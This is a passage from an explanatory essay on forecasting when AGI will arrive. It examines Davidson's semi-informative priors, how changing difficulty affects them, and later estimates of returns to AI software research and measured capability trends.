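| Half a virtual success instead of one | 6% |
| Counting starts in 2000 instead of 1956 | 10% |

Increasing the growth rate of AI research sevenfold, from 3% to 21%, makes AGI only between three and four times as likely, because faster growth means more failed trials in the past as well as more trials to come.

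Replacing the equal-chance assumption can have a much larger effect. Suppose a forecaster keeps the 25% chance for the first century and the expected growth of 4.3% a year, but gives every researcher-year the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The forecaster would expect cumulative effort to grow about 67-fold by 2056, but it grew 11% a year and was up about 800-fold by 2020. Given that much effort, the forecaster would have thought AGI 80% likely by 2020 and, when it didn't arrive, would give it a 78% chance by the end of 2036. If the forecaster had expected 11% growth from the beginning, that chance would be 3%. Under Davidson's rule, the same change in expected growth only lowers the chance from 8% to 4%. The rule keeps the forecast stable when effort grows unexpectedly fast, but that stability comes from the equal-chance assumption, not from anything economists have measured.

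The rule also allows for an extremely long wait. If the number of AI researchers grows by 4.3% a year until about 2100 and then stays constant, Davidson calculates a 67% chance that AGI takes more than 150 years and a 41% chance that it takes more than 1.2 million years. The second figure is still high because, with a constant number of researchers, cumulative research doubles few times even in a million years. Davidson welcomes the long tail as an expression of uncertainty. Someone who finds 41% absurd has a reason to doubt that the chance per doubling would stay constant once a doubling takes thousands of years.

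### Computing power, and the evidence left out

Davidson repeats the derivation but replaces researchers, R, with computing power, C. C is the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop a single AI system. The same two premises, a φ below 1 and an equal chance of AGI for each 1% rise in A, give a constant chance of AGI for each doubling of C.

Davidson chooses that chance by comparing the two inputs. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 halvings. At 11% annual growth, cumulative research on AI doubled about once in the same period. One doubling of research therefore appeared to be worth about 5.5 doublings of computation, and Davidson uses 5. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 7% if the most expensive system by that date uses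 $100 million of computation, and 13% if it uses $100 billion.

He averages these figures with others that start from estimates of the computation in a human childhood or in all of animal evolution. One of these others uses a log-uniform prior and gives 22%, the highest of his four methods. The average is 15%, which is higher than the 8% for researchers mainly because computation grows faster and so doubles more times in the same 16 years.

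Davidson's overall forecast is also about 8%, but he reaches it by weighting several rules. He initially gives 30% each to rules based on calendar years, researcher-years and computation, and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built. He then lowers each rule's weight according to how strongly it had predicted AGI before 2021. The forecast is 1% with less favourable inputs and 18% with more favourable ones.

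All these 2021 estimates deliberately leave out what AI systems can do. Davidson excludes comparisons between AI and human abilities, extrapolations of AI progress, estimates of how far the field has come, and AI researchers' opinions about when AGI will arrive. He even excludes the observation that the best systems of 2020 were clearly some way from AGI. He makes a small exception for the ImageNet result, though he admits his rules don't strictly allow it. He also accepts that ignoring the state of the field makes his forecasts for the first few years too high.

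The simplest correction is to rule those years out. If a forecaster in 2021 was sure that AGI wouldn't arrive before the end of 2025, Davidson's overall forecast for 2036 drops from 8% to 4.6%. For the researcher-year rule alone, the same correction leaves 27 trials after 171 failures, which gives a chance of about 5.5%. Most of the drop comes from losing five of the 16 years, since twelve more failures add little to the 159 already counted.

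## After 2021: what follows if the difficulty of AGI changes along the way

In both Cotton-Barratt's single problem and Davidson's 2021 derivation, effort grows while difficulty stays fixed. But inventions build on earlier ones, and a new tool can make an old problem easy. People also change their minds about what they are trying to build. Whether this undermines a constant chance per doubling of effort depends on what changes and how smoothly.

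### Research in stages

An obvious objection to Davidson's series of identical trials is that research happens in stages, so the earliest trials have no chance of success. A programmer in 1957 couldn't have built AGI by luck, because most of what it requires didn't exist yet.

Two readers of Epoch AI's guide to the report argued about this in the comments, using the light bulb as an example. One said that Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials as filaments. Carbonised cotton thread worked, and he would have finished sooner if he had tried it earlier. Each test was much like the last, as in Davidson's model. The other reader replied that Edison came late in the light bulb's development. Inventors in ancient Greece had no chance of making an electric light. Humphry Davy made expensive, short-lived lamps in the early nineteenth century, and the first patent came about 40 years before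 Edison's bulb. On this account, the chance of success was zero for most of history, rose as materials and the theory of electricity improved, and was roughly constant only for the last few years.

Both descriptions are reasonable, because they cover different periods. To apply Davidson's model to AGI, a forecaster has to assume that the field is already past the stage of Davy's lamps. The forecaster can't check that assumption knowing only how much work the field has done and that it hasn't succeeded.

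The academics who reviewed Davidson's report had related worries. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, pointed out that if AGI takes three breakthroughs, a forecaster has to recalculate the inputs after each one. The economist Robin Hanson, in his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), thought that the model left out too much to be reliable about the near future. If the true distribution of waiting times is a hump, a curve that falls from the start may still get the median about right, but it will poorly estimate a small chance of early success, such as Davidson's main result of 8% by 2036.

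The error could be large. With a first estimate of 1/300 per year and one virtual success, the median wait is 299 years and the chance of success within ten years is 3.2%. If the wait instead follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the same median and about two-thirds of its probability within a factor of three of that median, the ten-year chance is 0.1%. Over a century the two figures are much closer, at 25% and 16%.

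Davidson accepts that the chance was very low at first. His simplest remedy is to start counting later, so someone who thinks AI research had no chance of success in its first ten years can start in 1966. He admits that this is crude, since the true chance would have risen gradually. But he finds it unreasonable to assume that the chance was still very low in 1986, given how little anyone knew about the difficulty of AGI.

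He also argues that treating research as repeated trials affects the forecast less than it seems to. The forecast depends on how probability is spread over the amounts of effort AGI might require, and he expects any reasonable spread to change his result by less than a factor of two if the other inputs stay the same. One test gives every year the same probability as seen from 1956, whereas his own distribution gives later years less. With a first estimate of 1/300, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 5.3%, but with 1/100 it raises it from 8.9% to 16%. He concedes that the argument isn't conclusive and lists eleven distributions that he hadn't properly tried. The exception he can think of is a distribution that makes AGI unusually likely or unlikely between 2020 and 2036, which he thinks nobody in 1956 could have justified, though someone who has followed the field since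 then might be able to.

### Several required achievements

Davidson's most direct answer to the objection is a model in which AGI needs several separate achievements. These might be abilities, such as driving and teaching, or necessary breakthroughs. He compares this to forecasting that by 2036 physicists will have a unified theory, someone will have landed on Mars and a building will be taller than one kilometre. The natural approach is to estimate each chance separately and multiply them.

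Take two achievements, and keep Davidson's 25% chance of AGI in the first century. Each achievement then needs a 50% chance in that century, because 50% of 50% is 25%. In his formula this means a first estimate of about 1 in 100 for each, so the chance of completing both in the first year is about 1 in 10,000, instead of 1 in 300. After 64 years each has a 39% chance of being complete, which makes 15.2% for both. After 80 years the figures are 44.4% and 19.8%. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2020, its chance by 2036 is therefore

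(19.8 − 15.2) / (100 − 15.2) ≈ 5.4%.

So dividing AGI into two achievements raises the forecast from 4.2% to 5.4%. This happens because the total for the century stays at 25%, so when less of it falls in the early years, more has to fall later. Davidson's results for other inputs follow the same pattern.

| First estimate for AGI as one achievement | One achievement | Two | One hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
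| 1/50 | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

A forecaster who thinks a long list of requirements makes AGI harder has to lower the total by hand. Davidson says he had already done so when he chose 1/300. If he held the chance over the first 500 years fixed instead of the first 100, and made it low enough, the adjustment could be upward.

These figures treat each calendar year as a trial. To see how the chance per doubling of research changes, we can instead treat each 4.3% rise in cumulative effort as a trial, as in his central estimate. The next table does this for the same two achievements.

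| Doubling of research since the start | Chance of AGI, one achievement | Chance of AGI, two achievements |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5.2% | 2.0% |
| 2nd | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 3rd | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| 5th | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| 10th | 3.6% | 4.8% |

Each entry is the chance of success in that doubling if all earlier doublings have failed. With two achievements, the chance is much lower in the first doubling than in later ones, but it hardly changes from the third doubling on. On Davidson's figures, AI research had been through more than nine doublings by 2020. So the objection is right about the early years, but if AGI needs only two achievements, it has little effect on later doublings.

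More steps make the early period longer. Davidson also simulated a version in which researchers must complete the steps in order, at most one per trial. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI takes about 50 years to exceed the yearly chance in the simple model. After that, the two chances are within about a factor of two of each other.

They agree because the forecaster knows only that at least one step remains, and that step might be the last. If we know how many are missing, the forecast can be much lower. Davidson calculates that if AGI requires three independent achievements, all still missing after some 60 years of trying, the chance of AGI by 2036 is below 1%. With four it is 0.2% and with five 0.03%, although the chances by 2120 are still 14% and 8%. If each missing achievement has about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036, the chance that all four arrive by then is 0.2⁴, or about 0.2%.

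This result depends entirely on the assumption that the achievements are independent. If AGI needed 1,000 achievements and researchers had completed 997, Davidson's model would not raise the chance of completing the other three, because it treats success on one achievement as no evidence about any other. Most people would take the 997 successes as a good sign, and Davidson himself calls the assumption aggressive. At the opposite extreme, a single discovery might supply all four missing achievements, and the chance of getting all four would then be 20%, the same as the chance of getting one. So with four achievements missing, the forecast could be anywhere between 0.2% and 20%, depending on how closely they are connected.

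### When research changes the work that remains

Even in these models, each step has a fixed difficulty, but the threshold for AGI could move in three ways. The work AGI requires may change as tools and theory improve or new obstacles appear. Our estimate of that work may change even if the work itself doesn't. Or people may change what they mean by AGI.

We can study changes in the work itself with an invented example. Let R be cumulative effort, measured in multiples of what the field has already done, so R starts at 1. Let D be the total effort that would be enough for AGI with the methods of the day, in the same units. Suppose that it changes smoothly as research accumulates:

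D = D₀ · R^(−s)

D₀ is the requirement at the start, and s is how fast it falls. (This s is unrelated to the s in Davidson's derivation.) If s is 0.5, the requirement drops by 29% with each doubling of research, because researchers build better tools. If s is −0.5, it grows by 41% with each doubling, because they run into unforeseen obstacles. AGI arrives when R reaches D. The table shows when this happens if D₀ is 64.

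| s | Requirement when AGI arrives | Doublings of research needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 |
| 0 | 64 | 6 |
| −0.5 | 4,096 | 12 |

In general, effort R meets the requirement when R^(1+s) = D₀, so each doubling of R offsets 1 + s doublings of D₀. If s is −1 or lower, the requirement grows at least as fast as R, so R never meets it for any D₀ above 1.

Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know D₀ and holds a log-uniform prior, with belief spread evenly over the ten doublings from 1 to 1,024. If the difficulty is fixed, each doubling of research has a 10% chance of bringing AGI, as seen from the start. If it moves, the chance is

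10% · (1 + s),

which is 15% for s = 0.5 and 5% for s = −0.5. A smooth change in difficulty therefore leaves the chance per doubling constant and alters only its size.

Those are the chances before any work begins. After each doubling without success, the chance of success in the next doubling rises, as it does with any log-uniform prior with an upper limit.

| Doublings so far without AGI | Next doubling, s = 0.5 | Next doubling, s = 0 | Next doubling, s = −0.5 |
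|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 21% | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 17% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 100% | 25% | 7.1% |

The forecaster runs out of possible values for D₀ during the seventh doubling if s is 0.5, and after 20 doublings if s is −0.5. With a Pareto distribution, a constant 10% chance per doubling becomes a constant 14.6% if s is 0.5 and a constant 5.1% if s is −0.5.

The forecaster may not know s either. Suppose 0.5 and −0.5 seem equally likely. Seen from the start, the average chance of AGI is then 10% for each of the first six doublings, the same as if the difficulty were fixed. After four doublings without AGI, the forecaster should think it twice as likely that growing obstacles are making AGI harder as that better tools are making it easier, because the chance of getting this far without AGI was 80% in the first case and 40% in the second. The chance for the fifth doubling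 is still 17%, the same as for someone who assumed a fixed difficulty.

Halpern objected to this kind of averaging because it gives 50% both to a coin we know is fair and to a coin we know nothing about. He wanted forecasts to distinguish such cases by reporting several weighted probabilities instead of one average. In this example, the forecast for the fifth doubling would be 37.5% with a weight of one-third and 6.3% with a weight of two-thirds.

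The exponent φ in Jones's equation already describes how past progress helps or hinders later research. A forecaster who uses φ to calculate how fast AI's technology level rises, and then lowers the bar because tools are improving, counts the better tools twice. To avoid this, the exponent s should cover only what φ leaves out.

A forecaster can avoid s by estimating the total work researchers will have done when AGI arrives, with the help of any tools they invent on the way, rather than the work it would take with today's methods. This final total does not change as tools improve. In the example with D₀ = 64 and s = 0.5, it is 16. If a forecaster's belief about the total is spread evenly over ten doublings, each doubling should get 10%, whatever s is. Before adjusting for better tools, a forecaster therefore has to decide which of the two quantities the original guess was about. Davidson's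 comparison groups record how long past projects took with the tools developed along the way, which suggests that his estimates concern the final total.

### Outside help and sudden changes

The chance stays constant in the example because the requirement depends only on the field's own cumulative effort. But much of what helps a field comes from outside it. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* mentions that reviewers proposed other comparison groups for AGI, including the time from the first idea for a technology to its realisation, such as the wait for computers between Charles Babbage and Alan Turing. More work on Babbage's brass gears would have done little to shorten that wait, because electronics came from people working on telephones and radio.

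Suppose that computers become cheaper whatever AI researchers do, and that this halves the requirement for AGI every ten years. Research has no effect on the requirement, and belief about D₀ spans the same ten doublings. Each doubling of research then covers one doubling of D₀ directly, plus another for every decade it takes. If effort grows by 11% a year, a doubling takes 6.6 years and has a 16.6% chance of bringing AGI, as seen from the start. At 4.3% a year, it takes 16.5 years and has a 26.5% chance. Each doubling is more likely to succeed when the field grows slowly because the requirement has more time to fall.

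The chance per doubling is still constant as long as growth is steady, but not when growth slows. If a field has accumulated 1,000 researcher-years and keeps a constant staff of 100, its next three doublings take 10, 20 and 40 years, and their chances are 20%, 30% and 50%. The rule fails here even though nothing about the research has changed. Davidson's separate forecast based on computing power allows for cheaper computers, but not for other kinds of outside help. Outside events can also reduce the chance. Halpern gives the examples of a government hostile to AI research and a country that attacks another because it seems close to AGI.

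A sudden new approach breaks the pattern even without outside help. Suppose the difficulty stays fixed until research has doubled twice, and then a new idea cuts the research required to a sixteenth. As seen from the start, the first two doublings each have a 10% chance of bringing AGI. The new idea has a 40% chance of bringing it with no further research, because the research already done is now enough for any D₀ between 4 and 64. After that, each doubling again has a 10% chance until the possible values of D₀ run out.

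If nobody knows when the idea will come, the forecast spreads its effect over many doublings, although the effect will actually come all at once. Suppose that exactly one such idea will arrive, and that it is equally likely to do so in any of the ten doublings. Each of the first six doublings then has a 14% chance, with 10% from ordinary work and 4% from the idea, which has a one-in-ten chance of arriving and adding 40%. A constant chance per doubling can therefore be a reasonable forecast when nobody knows when a jump will come. It stops being reasonable once the jump has happened or researchers have good reason to think it is close.

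Measured technologies sometimes advance in large jumps. AI Impacts, the group that collected the mathematical conjectures, looked for such jumps in 37 technology trends and found ten events that each advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at its earlier pace. One was the arrival of the first atomic bombs, measured by explosive energy for a given weight. AI Impacts included many of the trends because people had suggested they might contain a jump, so ten events in 37 trends probably overstates how common such jumps are.

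### A hard problem or a bad approach

Our estimate of the difficulty can change even when the difficulty doesn't. Failure has at least two possible explanations, a hard problem or a bad approach, and they have different implications for a team about to try something new.

Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and a team's approach is equally likely to be good or bad. A bad approach never works. With a good approach, each year of work has a 1 in 2 chance of success if the problem is easy and a 1 in 20 chance if it is hard. The team works for three years and fails.

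| | Before starting | After three failed years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the problem is hard | 50% | 62% |
| Chance that the team's approach is good | 50% | 33% |
| Chance of success next year with the same approach | 14% | 3.5% |
| Chance of success next year with a new approach | 14% | 11% |

Three failures cut the chance for the old approach to a quarter of what it was, but they hardly affect the chance for an untried one. A forecaster who knows only that three years have passed can't choose between 3.5% and 11%, because the choice depends on whether the team has changed its approach.

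Another possible explanation for the failure to develop AGI is that it is impossible. Davidson tried assigning this a 20% probability in 1956. If the estimated chance of success in the first year, assuming AGI is possible, was 1/300, then 64 years of failure raise the probability that it is impossible only to 23%, because a forecaster with such a low estimate had no reason to expect success by 2020. If the first-year estimate was 1/10, the probability rises to 67%. Davidson considers such a large shift implausible and treats it as a reason to reject high first-year estimates.

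He concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 usually keeps the estimate for 2036 below 15%, but can't by itself justify one below 5%. The upper limit depends on when the count of failures starts. With his high inputs for researcher-years, the estimate is 15% if the count starts in 1956 and 25% if it starts in 2000. Someone who thinks twentieth-century methods were a bad approach that the field has since given up has a reason to prefer the later start.

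Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much a change of approach can matter. Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. For a long time mathematicians worked on one exponent at a time. Fermat dealt with n = 4, Leonhard Euler with 3 in the eighteenth century, and others with 5 and 7 in the nineteenth. Ernst Kummer then found a method that covered many exponents at once, including nearly all those below 100. By 1993 mathematicians had used computers to check every exponent up to four million.

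On that scale, the range of settled exponents grew a million-fold after Euler, or about 20 doublings. Davidson assumes that every 1% rise in AI's technology level is equally likely to bring AGI. If every 1% rise in the range of exponents had been equally likely to bring a proof, each of those doublings would have had the same chance of producing one. But checking exponents could never have completed the proof, because there are infinitely many of them. It could only have ended the search by finding a counterexample.

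The proof came from another part of mathematics. In the mid-1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that any counterexample to Fermat's claim would produce a strange elliptic curve, a type of curve that number theorists had studied for other reasons. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that such a curve would contradict an existing conjecture about elliptic curves, so proving the relevant part of that conjecture would also prove Fermat's claim. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, and in 1994 he repaired a gap in it with Richard Taylor's help.

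Consider a forecaster at the end of 1986 who knew only that the theorem had resisted proof for 349 years. With Davidson's first estimate for conjectures, 1/170, and one virtual success, the chance of a proof by the end of 1994 was

8 / (169 + 349 + 8) ≈ 1.5%.

Ribet's result was a good reason to raise that figure, but even experts didn't know by how much, and many of them thought the conjecture about elliptic curves was out of reach too. The example also shows that cumulative effort can be hard to measure. Work on elliptic curves before Frey's suggestion turned out to count as work on Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody would have included it at the time.

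### A different goal

People can also move the threshold by redefining the goal. If a forecaster replaces AGI with a chess program of grandmaster strength, or with a system far beyond any human, the forecast should change. In Davidson's method, it changes only if the forecaster chooses different inputs. Davidson says he would do so for a large change of goal, because he would compare a chess program with different past technologies, but admits he might not for a small one.

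Small changes in the definition of AGI can matter a good deal. Suppose again that belief about a fixed difficulty is spread evenly over ten doublings of research effort, and that five have passed without AGI. The next doubling has a 20% chance of success. Now people adopt a stricter definition, which takes four times as much effort to satisfy. The next two doublings then have no chance of success, because even the easiest remaining case needs two more doublings than before. The chance falls from 20% to zero even though no more research has failed and the technology hasn't changed. After those two doublings, it returns to 20%. If people relax the definition instead, they may find that an existing system already meets it, in which case the last few doublings were wrongly recorded as failures.

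One commenter on Epoch AI's guide thought that a loose goal helps Davidson's model. They argued that nobody can identify in advance the invention that will turn out to be AI, because people give the name to whatever works. Many designs could then succeed, so a series of varied attempts is more like a lottery than a search for one specified machine would be. The other commenter thought that the model still described a series of attempts at one thing chosen beforehand. The inference needs a goal broad enough to allow many designs but precise enough to give a single date, and disputes over whether AGI has already arrived suggest that common usage of the term doesn't provide such a goal.

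The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who also reviewed the report, objected to giving an answer as precise as 7.3% to a vague question with rough inputs. They preferred a wider range and suggested that the evidence might not support any exact probability.

The requirements for AGI can change even if nobody rewrites the definition. Davidson's definition includes a cost limit, so a program that does a lawyer's work for $50 an hour fails while lawyers charge $40 but passes once they charge $60.

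## 2024–2026: evidence from AI research itself

In 2021 Davidson had no measure of AI's technology level, so he based the claim that research gets harder on studies of chips, crops and medicine. Researchers have since tried to measure this effect directly in AI software. Their estimates suggest that AI research gets harder, though less steeply than plant breeding or research in the economy as a whole. They are rough estimates, partly because AI researchers' computing power grew along with their numbers.

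### Doublings of software per doubling of research

The usual measure of AI software is efficiency, meaning how little computation a program needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new training method matches last year's score with half the computation, efficiency has doubled. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines the return to research, r, as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles once. If A is efficiency, r is the m in Davidson's derivation. When r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the one before. When r is 0.5, it takes four times as much.

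Most of the published values come from one study, *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). Its best data are on Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes and estimate how many rating points each new version gains. Doubling the computation adds about 99 points, so the ratings show how the program's efficiency has changed over time. The study uses the number of tests as a measure of research effort.

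For the other kinds of software, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement and a count of the people publishing in the field. They started from deliberately vague beliefs about r and updated them on that single data point, so they could not check whether Jones's equation fits. The table combines figures from Forethought and from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarizes the study. For the last column, we assume a 10% chance of AGI each time A doubles, as in the earlier comparison of chips and corn.

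| Field | r | Error range | Gain per doubling of research | Chance of AGI per doubling of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 | 19% | 3% |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | 78% | 8% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | not significantly above 1 | 114% | 11% |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 164% | 14% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | not significantly above 1 | 203% | 16% |
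| Logic (SAT) solvers | 3.5 | not significantly above 1 | 1,030% | 31% |

(Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and SAT solvers look for ways to satisfy a logical formula. The range for computer vision runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.)

All five software estimates lie between the values for corn (0.14) and chips (5). They are compatible with step 1 of the inference, because research productivity falls in percentage terms for any positive, finite r. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

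But in most of these fields, efficiency more than doubles with each doubling of research, so it matters much more than it did for corn whether a forecaster gives equal chances to equal percentage increases in A or to equal amounts added to it. With computer vision's r of 1.4, each doubling of research adds about 2.6 times as much to A as the one before. A forecaster who gives equal chances to equal amounts would therefore expect the chance of AGI to be about 2.6 times as high during each doubling as during the one before, as long as that chance stays small.

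The method itself also has a problem when research effort and output both grow exponentially, because the data then show only the ratio of their growth rates. The conclusion that research is getting harder depends on assuming that extra effort causes extra output. Erdil and colleagues tested this on the American productivity figures that Bloom and colleagues had used. The two series rise together so closely that 66 yearly observations give about as much information on the separate effects as three independent ones would. Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that the number of researchers has no effect on productivity. Few people believe that, but the reasons for doubting it have to come from outside these data.

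Later reports also don't add much independent evidence. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) acknowledge that both their paper and Forethought's earlier one draw heavily on Epoch's estimates. The economic model *GATE* (2025) uses an r of 1.25 for software from the same Epoch study and allows for about tenfold uncertainty in the parameter derived from that value.

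### How fast AI software improves

Language models are closer to most people's idea of AGI than chess programs or SAT solvers are. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for them in two ways. Counts of published papers gave a central value above 1, with a wide error range. Since papers are a poor stand-in for research at companies, they also used figures for OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computation about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of language models in general grew about threefold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1. Computation gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, so

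r = 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

The fraction's numerator and denominator are both uncertain. The denominator leaves out research done outside OpenAI, although OpenAI's work often builds on academic research. Language models also use residual connections, which pass information past some of a network's layers and owe much to computer vision research. If academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, as Ho and Whitfill think likely, including it would raise r.

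Estimates of the numerator differ even more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several. The lowest come from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), and the highest from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Some cover only pre-training, the phase in which a language model learns to predict text, while others cover all of training. The last column of the table divides each growth rate by the growth of research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues assume triples every year.

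| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Pre-training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Pre-training, all sizes together | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whole process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Whole process, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to include. A measure of pre-training leaves out better methods for the later phases of training, which have improved language models a great deal. But even the three figures for pre-training differ by a factor of two.

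### What growth in computing power hides

Researchers usually infer the efficiency of AI software, because nobody observes it directly. They estimate how much extra computation alone should have improved a system, and credit any further improvement to software. If some software works better only on large computers, this method gives the wrong answer, because growth in computation then looks like progress in software.

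Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. Suppose a system's ability is its computation multiplied by the quality of its algorithms, but any quality above the amount of computation has no effect. If the algorithms have a quality of 1,000, a system with 10 units of computation has an ability of 10 × 10, or 100, and a system with 20 units has an ability of 20 × 20, or 400. An observer who divides ability by computation would conclude that the quality of the algorithms rose from 10 to 20, even though it stayed at 1,000 and the company only bought more chips.

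Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect in real systems. Ho and colleagues (2024) had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. Multiplying the separate savings gives a reduction of almost 22-fold, but the improvements together reduced computation only about eightfold. Even with published estimates for improvements they couldn't test, the total stayed below 100-fold.

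The researchers then compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced after its introduction in 2017. They tested both at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. In the experiments, it needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of accuracy and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. If the trend holds at larger scales, the advantage was about 77-fold at the computing levels of 2017 and over 350-fold at those of 2023.

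| Source of the gain, at 2023 computing levels | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 |
| All the other improvements | 2.6 |
| Together | about 3,360 |

The innovations in the first two rows account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. They still account for most of it if the measured difference in scaling is wrong by a quarter in either direction. The total is equivalent to a 2.1-fold gain a year, compared with 2.8-fold in the earlier study. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better training data, which may explain part of the gap. Their figures are long extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny by current standards.

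If they are right, a few discoveries can produce a smooth curve of rising efficiency. The transformer, invented in 2017, kept adding to measured progress for years because companies kept building larger models. Average progress per AI researcher would then be a poor guide to how hard the next discovery of that kind will be. It would also be harder to tell whether AI research has behaved like Kortum's series of records or like a search for one missing piece.

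The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of the model at a time. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold. Davidson assumes that each doubling of A has the same chance of producing AGI. If A is efficiency relative to the LSTM, it doubles about every 17 months, but if A is efficiency relative to the ordinary transformer, it never changes, and the assumption implies no chance of AGI. The choice of scale, which looked abstract in the 2021 derivation, therefore changes the estimate in practice.

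*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that existing estimates of r all come from a period when computing power grew fast, so some of the gains credited to software research may have needed larger computers. Researchers also use computing power for their experiments. If OpenAI's staff had doubled while its computing power stayed the same, then on Ho and Whitfill's assumptions only the third of research input that comes from people would have grown, so r for researchers alone would be about 0.32. Ignoring computing power and dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of staff gives 1.3. If each doubling of A brings a 10% chance of AGI, the chance per doubling of researcher-years is 3% when r is 0.32 and 13% when it is 1.3.

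Davidson made one forecast based on researcher-years and another based on computing power. The two inputs grew together, so it is hard to tell from the history of AI which one drove progress. Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments, such as randomly assigning research teams different computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

### A steady index and a sudden pass

Epoch's Capabilities Index could now serve as the scale that Davidson's derivation lacked. It combines results from many tests into one number, and the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 0.065 points for each 1% increase in effective computation (computation multiplied by software efficiency), so a tenfold increase adds about 15 points. Training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year and efficiency perhaps threefold, which should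 add 16 to 18 points a year, close to the observed 15.

On this scale, each point represents the same percentage increase in effective computation. If A is effective computation, the equal-chance assumption means that every point on the index is equally likely to bring AGI. This is easier to judge than a claim about an unnamed technology level. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. A forecaster can look at what these systems get wrong and consider whether the next ten points are more likely to bring AGI than ten points in the middle of the range were.

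A single test can move very differently from the index. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. The best score on it rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch corrected the problem set in between, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of a rise that large.

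A score can jump like this without any sudden change in AI. Suppose the index rises by a steady 1.25 points a month, and the chance of solving a typical problem follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the index rises. The next table shows such a curve fitted to the two FrontierMath scores.

| Months since July 2025 | Points gained on the index | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 4 | 5 | 26% |
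| 8 | 10 | 70% |
| 12 | 15 | 94% |
| 14 | 17.5 | 97.6% |

The second period of four months adds as much to the index as the first but about twice as much to the score. The problems are of similar difficulty, so they all come within reach at about the same time. A test whose problems varied more in difficulty would show a gentler rise. (The real path may have been less regular. Astra scores 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch's index, so its mathematics is ahead of its general level.)

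The chance of passing 90% was therefore close to zero for years and then close to certain within a single year, while research effort and the index grew steadily throughout. A constant chance per doubling would have been a poor forecast for anyone who could place the problems on the index, as with the fixed bar in Kortum's model.

We can place a test on the index once systems of different strengths have each solved part of it. AGI has no such partial scores because it isn't a list of problems. FrontierMath covers one subject, and its problems have checkable answers. AGI would also have to do work with no agreed answer, so a system could pass every existing test and still fail at tasks that no test covers.

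### Forecasting from measured ability

Davidson intended his method for people who can't measure how far a field has come and how fast it is moving. Many forecasters now think they can measure both for AI. A common measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes in half of its attempts. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimate that the time horizon doubles every four to four and a half months.

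A forecaster can turn such a trend into a date by choosing a horizon that would be long enough and counting the doublings that remain. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, takes seven doublings. At four months each, that is 28 months.

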